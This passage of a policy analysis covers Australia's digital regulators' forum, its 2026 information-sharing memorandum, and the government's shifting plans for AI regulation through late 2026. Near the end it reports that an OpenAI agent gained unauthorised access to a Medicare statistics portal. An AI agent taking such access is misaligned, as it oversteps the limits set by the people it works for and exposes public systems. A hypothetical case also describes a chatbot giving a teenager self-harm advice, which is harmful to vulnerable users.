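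The government does not appear to have endorsed the forum. When DP-REG announced its memorandum in June 2026, it mentioned neither an endorsement nor new funding. DP-REG has no end date, so it can continue without an endorsement, but it lacks a budget that would survive a change of priorities in any of the four agencies.

### The 2026 memorandum

The four agency heads signed the memorandum between 28 May and 2 June 2026, and AdNews' *Regulators join forces on digital platform oversight* (2026) reported the signing on 17 June. A member may share information if it reasonably thinks that doing so would help another member regulate platforms or serve the forum's aims, if no law prevents the sharing, and if the other member has agreed to receive the information.

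Suppose the ACCC is investigating fake investment advertisements on a social network and believes ACMA has information about text messages from the same scammers. The ACCC would write to ACMA's contact officer, explaining why it wants the information, how it would use it and who else might see it. ACMA would check whether secrecy or privacy rules prevent disclosure. It could then share the material with conditions, share only part of it, or refuse "for any reason". If someone later sought the material through a court, a Senate committee or a freedom of information request, the ACCC would normally have to tell ACMA.

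The memorandum also covers joint training, staff exchanges and joint publications. It creates no binding legal or financial obligations and gives nobody new powers to demand information from companies or disclose secrets. The agencies could already share data where the law allowed, so the main gain is a clear procedure. That could matter because officials who are unsure how to share information safely may not share it at all.

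One clause of the memorandum improves on the 2023 report's design by adding a procedure for disagreements between regulators. Contact officers try to resolve a disagreement first, then their managers, and finally the members of DP-REG's steering committee. If the committee can't agree, no member can make the final decision. Any member can leave the memorandum with 14 days' notice.

For scams, legislation determines each regulator's role. The four agencies expect the ACCC to be both the general regulator and the regulator for digital platforms under the Scams Prevention Framework, with ACMA responsible for telecommunications. This is closer to the lead-agency rule in the biotechnology case study than to anything DP-REG could arrange by itself.

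Some of the hardest coordination also happens outside the forum. On 23 April 2026, eSafety and the OAIC signed their own memorandum on the age checks that some online services must carry out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner and Office of the Australian Information Commissioner signed a memorandum*. Age checks can protect children, but they may require people to hand over personal information, so safety and privacy can conflict. The two agencies most affected dealt with this between themselves, five weeks before the first signature on the four-way agreement. Years of meetings at DP-REG may have made that easier, though there is no direct evidence of this.

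### The British forum and the evidence of results

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is the obvious comparison, because it is older and has shared funding. The competition, privacy and communications regulators founded it in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. Australia's forum had not added a financial regulator after four years. The Dutch forum, founded in 2021, includes one.

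In December 2023, the DRCF published a paper on immersive technologies by its emerging technologies team (DRCF, 2023), 21 months before DP-REG published one on the same subject. The British privacy regulator was already lending staff to the DRCF in 2022–23, while DP-REG's two most recent annual reports give no staff numbers or budget.

Better funding has not clearly produced better regulation. Cramer judged the DRCF the most transparent of the five forums and also gave Australia credit for its website and publications. But when the research was done, apparently in early 2025, none of the five had carried out any joint regulation. Joint regulation is a demanding test for bodies that have no regulatory powers. A fairer test would be whether each agency makes better decisions because of what it learns from the others.

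Cramer thinks such learning is the forums' main strength, because a regulator that knows only its own field can miss how a platform's business works as a whole. Cramer also argues that a forum without a memorandum lacks a clear foundation for sharing information and coordinating action. DP-REG now has a memorandum, but it provides a fairly weak foundation because it lets any member refuse any request.

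Journalists have been less patient. Cropp (2024), in *Australia's digital regulators are talking to each other. Is it enough?*, wrote that Australia's recent political leaders had talked tough about the big platforms but done little, though sharing information was quickly becoming essential for enforcers who wanted to restrain global companies. The two views are compatible. Regulators facing the same few companies have good reason to talk, and ministers can cite those talks when they would rather not legislate.

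Besides the four papers, DP-REG made at least five joint submissions to government and parliamentary inquiries between February 2023 and October 2024. In 2025 its members joined companies, academics and civil society groups in panel discussions organised by Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney. They also meet their counterparts from Britain, Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands through an international network.

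There is much less evidence of better regulation. In the 2023–24 report, the members wrote that they were trying to reduce the overlap between their transparency arrangements with platforms. Less overlap would be a real benefit, and it would be easy to measure by counting the demands on each platform before and after. DP-REG's report for the following year includes no such count and does not discuss the overlap.

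Figures on harm are also inconclusive about DP-REG's effect. In a survey for the ACCC in late 2024, 72% of people who had used a general online marketplace in the past year had encountered at least one potentially unfair practice, such as a hidden charge or an accidental subscription. These practices were still common more than two years after DP-REG began, but the ACCC attributes much of the problem to gaps in consumer law, which DP-REG cannot close.

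Some of the forum's successes would also be invisible to outsiders, for example if the OAIC persuaded eSafety to drop a conflicting piece of guidance before publication. DP-REG could still report how many requests for information its members make under the memorandum, how many they refuse and how long answers take, without revealing anything about a case, although the memorandum does not require this.

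## Existing regulators or new law for AI, 2023 to 2026

Arguments about regulating AI often conflate two questions: whether companies need new legal duties, such as testing a model before releasing it, and which body should enforce those duties. Parliament could pass an AI Act and leave the ACCC to enforce it, or create an AI regulator with hardly any law to enforce. Weaver and O'Connor wrote mostly about the second question. The Australian government changed its mind twice between 2024 and 2026 about whether new duties were needed.

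### Three options

The first option is for existing regulators to apply existing law. Most Australian law doesn't depend on the technology used, so a business that misleads its customers breaks consumer law whether it does so through a salesperson or a chatbot. The best argument for this option is that the law is already in force and experienced agencies already enforce it. A Treasury review found that Australians have the same consumer protections for AI products as for traditional goods, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan of December 2025. A separate AI law could also give companies two sets of rules for the same conduct. The drawback is that much existing law applies only after someone has suffered harm.

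The second option keeps the existing regulators but gives them new duties to enforce. One such duty starts on 10 December 2026. As Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, explains, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The OAIC has issued guidance on the change, and no new agency was necessary. A larger example is the proposed digital duty of care. Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* contrasts it with the Online Safety Act's present model, which relies on users' complaints, whereas a duty of care would make companies assess and reduce risks before harm occurs. (That contrast is a little too sharp, because the Act also has enforceable industry codes.)

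This option is close to what most of the 2022 interviewees wanted. It appeals because regulators who know a field can recognise harm in it. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no single field, so four agencies could each ask the same developer for a different safety assessment.

The third option is a new law with its own AI regulator. The argument for it is that some risks arise while a company is building and securing a model, before anyone uses it in a particular field such as banking or medicine. In its 2024 *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*, the industry department noted that Australia had few rules for this "upstream" stage, unlike for gene or nuclear technology. A single regulator could hire the scarce people who know how to test advanced models, and the few companies that build them would deal with one body.

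Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, has made an argument that supports this option. In a speech about the government's AI Safety Institute, he separated near-term harms, which are familiar work for consumer protection, from the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. He said that by the time the evidence of a frontier risk is undeniable, it may be too late to get ahead of it. The institute can only study such risks and advise on them, so if Charlton is right about the timing, somebody probably also needs the power to act early.

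The ACCC's 2019 objections to a new platform regulator also apply here, but unevenly. The time a new agency would need to build up skills is a weaker objection for frontier AI, because none of the four regulators ordinarily tests frontier models. The risk that the agency would end up serving the companies it oversees is, if anything, more serious, because so few companies build these models.

A government can also mix the options, with different answers for different risks, and by late 2026 Australia was planning to do so.

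### One harm, four regulators

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot that runs on another company's model. It advertises the chatbot as safe for teenagers. The chatbot then tells a distressed 15-year-old how to hurt themselves, and the company keeps the whole conversation and uses it to improve the product.

eSafety could ask whether the service broke an industry code under the Online Safety Act. The ACCC could take the company to court over the claim that the chatbot was safe. If the Privacy Act covers the company, the OAIC could investigate what it did with the child's information. ACMA would have little to do unless the company had promoted the chatbot through spam or broadcast advertising.

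Three agencies have overlapping roles here and may want different things. The OAIC might want the company to delete the conversations while eSafety or the ACCC still needs them as evidence. The agencies could coordinate under the memorandum that DP-REG's members signed in 2026, by sharing what they know where the law allows and having their senior staff try to settle who acts first.

Suppose the company that built the underlying model never tested how the model responds to distressed teenagers in long conversations, or found the problem and told nobody. It made no promises to the public and never held the child's data. None of the four regulators has a general power to make a developer test a model before release or report the results. Depending on the facts, one of them might still find a way to bring a case, but probably only after the harm had occurred.

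More coordination among the four agencies would not close this gap. An information-sharing agreement lets the OAIC pass on a test result that it holds, but gives nobody the right to demand one from the developer. Parliament could create that right by giving eSafety a new power (the second option) or by creating a new body (the third). This case therefore needs new legal duties, but who should enforce them remains an open question.

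### The guardrails that never became law

The government's first large consultation on the subject ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. The government asked whether Australia had the right governance arrangements for AI. DP-REG's four members sent a joint submission that September on how AI affected competition, consumer protection, privacy, online safety and the media. Regulators are well placed to explain what their own laws cover, but it is less clear that they are the right people to ask whether someone else should regulate AI.

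In January 2024 the government replied that there was broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough. It then set up a temporary expert group to advise on mandatory rules. In September the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, writing that consultations had shown the current system to be "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks. The guardrails would require both developers and the organisations using their systems to take steps to prevent harm to people. According to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, these included testing, risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. The guardrails would not apply to low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries.

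The department offered three ways to put the guardrails into law:

- amend existing laws field by field
- pass a framework law, with matching amendments to existing laws
- pass a new AI Act covering the whole economy

The three routes differ mainly in which laws Parliament would put the duties in. Even an AI Act could leave enforcement with existing regulators, such as the ACCC and the OAIC, rather than a new one.

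In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended in an interim report pausing the guardrails until the government had finished looking for gaps in existing law. The Commission thought AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, partly because AI often gives people a new way to do something the law already forbids, and partly because unnecessary rules would hold back a valuable technology.

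The Commission's estimates of the gains reached 4.3% in labour productivity and $116 billion in GDP. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* called these projections speculative and objected that they left out the costs of misuse and regulatory failure. It also cited first-hand experience of unclear rules slowing innovation because businesses didn't know how to comply. This point is a reasonable reply to the economic argument, but it supports clear rules more than new ones. A regulator could make some rules clearer by publishing better guidance on the laws it already enforces.

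The department had already described a fairly large gap, the shortage of upstream rules, so there was less reason to look for gaps first. A review of consumer law or copyright was never likely to close that gap.

The government largely adopted the Commission's position. In the National AI Plan of December 2025, it made existing laws the foundation of its approach and left each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field, although the department responsible for the plan had called the existing system unfit in September 2024. The law firm Maddocks reported that the government had confirmed it would not proceed with the mandatory guardrails.

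The plan did include a new body, the AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators. Regulators would report any gaps in the law to the institute. This is better than having no process, because the institute can collect and compare reports from several agencies. But it can't change the law, so closing a gap still requires action by a minister and then Parliament. The government promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary, but it didn't explain how it would decide that.

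By April 2026 the Australian Government was describing AI much as Weaver and O'Connor might have. In its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), it wrote that AI cuts across every portfolio and that the government's goals required coordination across government. Almost any government would agree with that, so the similarity is weak evidence that anyone had gone back to the two reports.

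Both reports are among the documents tabled in the New South Wales Parliament's inquiry into artificial intelligence. Tabling puts them before the committee but doesn't commit it to agreeing with them.

### The Office of AI

The government changed its mind a second time in July 2026. On 15 July it created an Office of AI and promised national AI standards, which it expected to put into law early in 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. Five days later, six ministers released a joint statement, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. These included the digital duty of care, a second round of privacy reform, safety at work and consumer problems such as surveillance pricing, where a seller uses data about people to set what they pay. In August, Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according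 to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

Most of these priorities would give new duties to existing regulators. They also resemble the situation Weaver and O'Connor designed their model for, in which related reforms move through separate portfolios at the same time. IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* welcomed the renewed energy but asked whether the plan was coherent. Neely, a consultant, saw a risk for companies when rules arrive piece by piece, because each one looks too narrow to be urgent.

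The new Office sits in PM&C, where Weaver and O'Connor had wanted their Tech Policy Coordination Office. Both designs use a central department to bring together work that several ministers share, but the offices' jobs are quite different. The recommended office would coordinate all technology policy without writing laws. The new Office is to design and legislate the AI standards and help to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*.

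So one office is writing the rules for an industry while trying to attract it. Masters had suggested separate offices for regulating technology and developing it. The two aims don't always conflict, since a company choosing where to build an expensive data centre may well prefer clear rules. But when they do conflict, the office will find it easier to give way on safety, because people can measure the investment it attracts in billions of dollars but mostly can't see its successes on safety.

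The resemblance to the 2023 report may be a coincidence. Governments often put an issue in the Prime Minister's department when they want several ministers to take it seriously, and did so long before the Tech Policy Design Centre existed. The July release doesn't mention the more distinctive parts of the model, which were a council of department heads, a public policy register and a larger regulators' forum.

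### From data centres to frontier models

The Office's first consultation, which ran from 18 September to 9 October 2026, was mainly about data centres. In *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure*, the department listed energy, water, local communities, infrastructure, workforce skills and the thresholds for different data centres as topics, but did not list AI safety.

The consultation paper itself, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026), did include safety among the conditions for companies that train AI models in Australia. These companies would have to meet safety and security requirements and report certain AI incidents to federal authorities, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). The article also quoted Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying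 that the government did not want to legislate for every possible risk, because Australia might then miss out on investment.

The training conditions left an obvious gap in protection for Australians, because most of the frontier models they use are trained overseas. A developer could avoid the conditions by training elsewhere and still sell its chatbot in Australia, so the conditions would bind only the developers most willing to accept them.

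The government announced a much wider plan on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. The new rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The New Indian Express. At least on paper, this would close the gap in regulation.

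White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* says the plan would require companies to assess risks, secure their models during development and deployment, allow independent evaluations, publish their safety frameworks and quickly report incidents. A new AI safety regulator would monitor compliance and could impose "significant" penalties. The AI Safety Institute would work with the regulator on technical oversight.

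In the chatbot example, if the model counts as frontier AI, these duties would apply to its developer, which the four existing regulators could not easily reach. An independent evaluator might find the dangerous advice before release. The plan might not help if the chatbot used a smaller model, so much of the gap could remain. The digital duty of care would have to cover that part, if Parliament passes it.

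None of this was law by late November. In *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, Mills (2026) expected legislation in early 2027 and noted that the government had not yet specified the penalties, although the article ran under a headline that Australia "legislates" six obligations. Neely, writing on 25 November, also said the government intended to legislate the standards. The draft bills the government had released by then were for privacy and the digital duty of care, which are separate reforms.

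A review of AI-related cyber risks added to the confusion. The government accepted all 18 of its recommendations on the day of the announcement. The review recommends that officials consider deadlines for reporting incidents, but it creates no duty to report anything, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out. The ministers' plan for mandatory reporting goes further, and it too needs an Act of Parliament.

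### Would the 2022 interviewees object?

An AI safety regulator is much closer to eSafety, a specialist body for one part of technology, than to the super tech regulator that all 32 interviewees rejected in 2022. The interviewees were divided on specialist bodies but agreed that emerging technologies might need new powers.

Their objections are still a good test of the design. They feared that a technology regulator would become an "everything regulator". A regulator for all AI would have the same problem, since AI is now used in hospital software, job applications and supermarket pricing, and it would have to share nearly every case with another regulator. A regulator that oversees how a few companies build and secure frontier models would have a far narrower job. The ACCC could keep handling misleading advertisements, including those written by AI, without consulting the new body on what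 counts as misleading.

The boundary will be harder to maintain in practice. If a frontier model leaks private conversations, the developer may have to report a security incident to the AI regulator and a data breach to the OAIC. Both agencies would have good reason to investigate, and they could disagree about whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The Act could name a lead agency for each kind of incident, as American officials did for biotechnology in 1986 and as Australia is doing for scams. Settling this while drafting the law would be much easier than leaving it to a voluntary forum afterwards.

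The government has so far emphasised partners outside DP-REG. White reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, wanted the new duties to increase cooperation with the Australian Signals Directorate (an intelligence and cyber security agency) and the National Office of Cyber Security. Both are sensible partners for protecting a model from theft. DP-REG's four members could still invite the AI regulator to join the forum.
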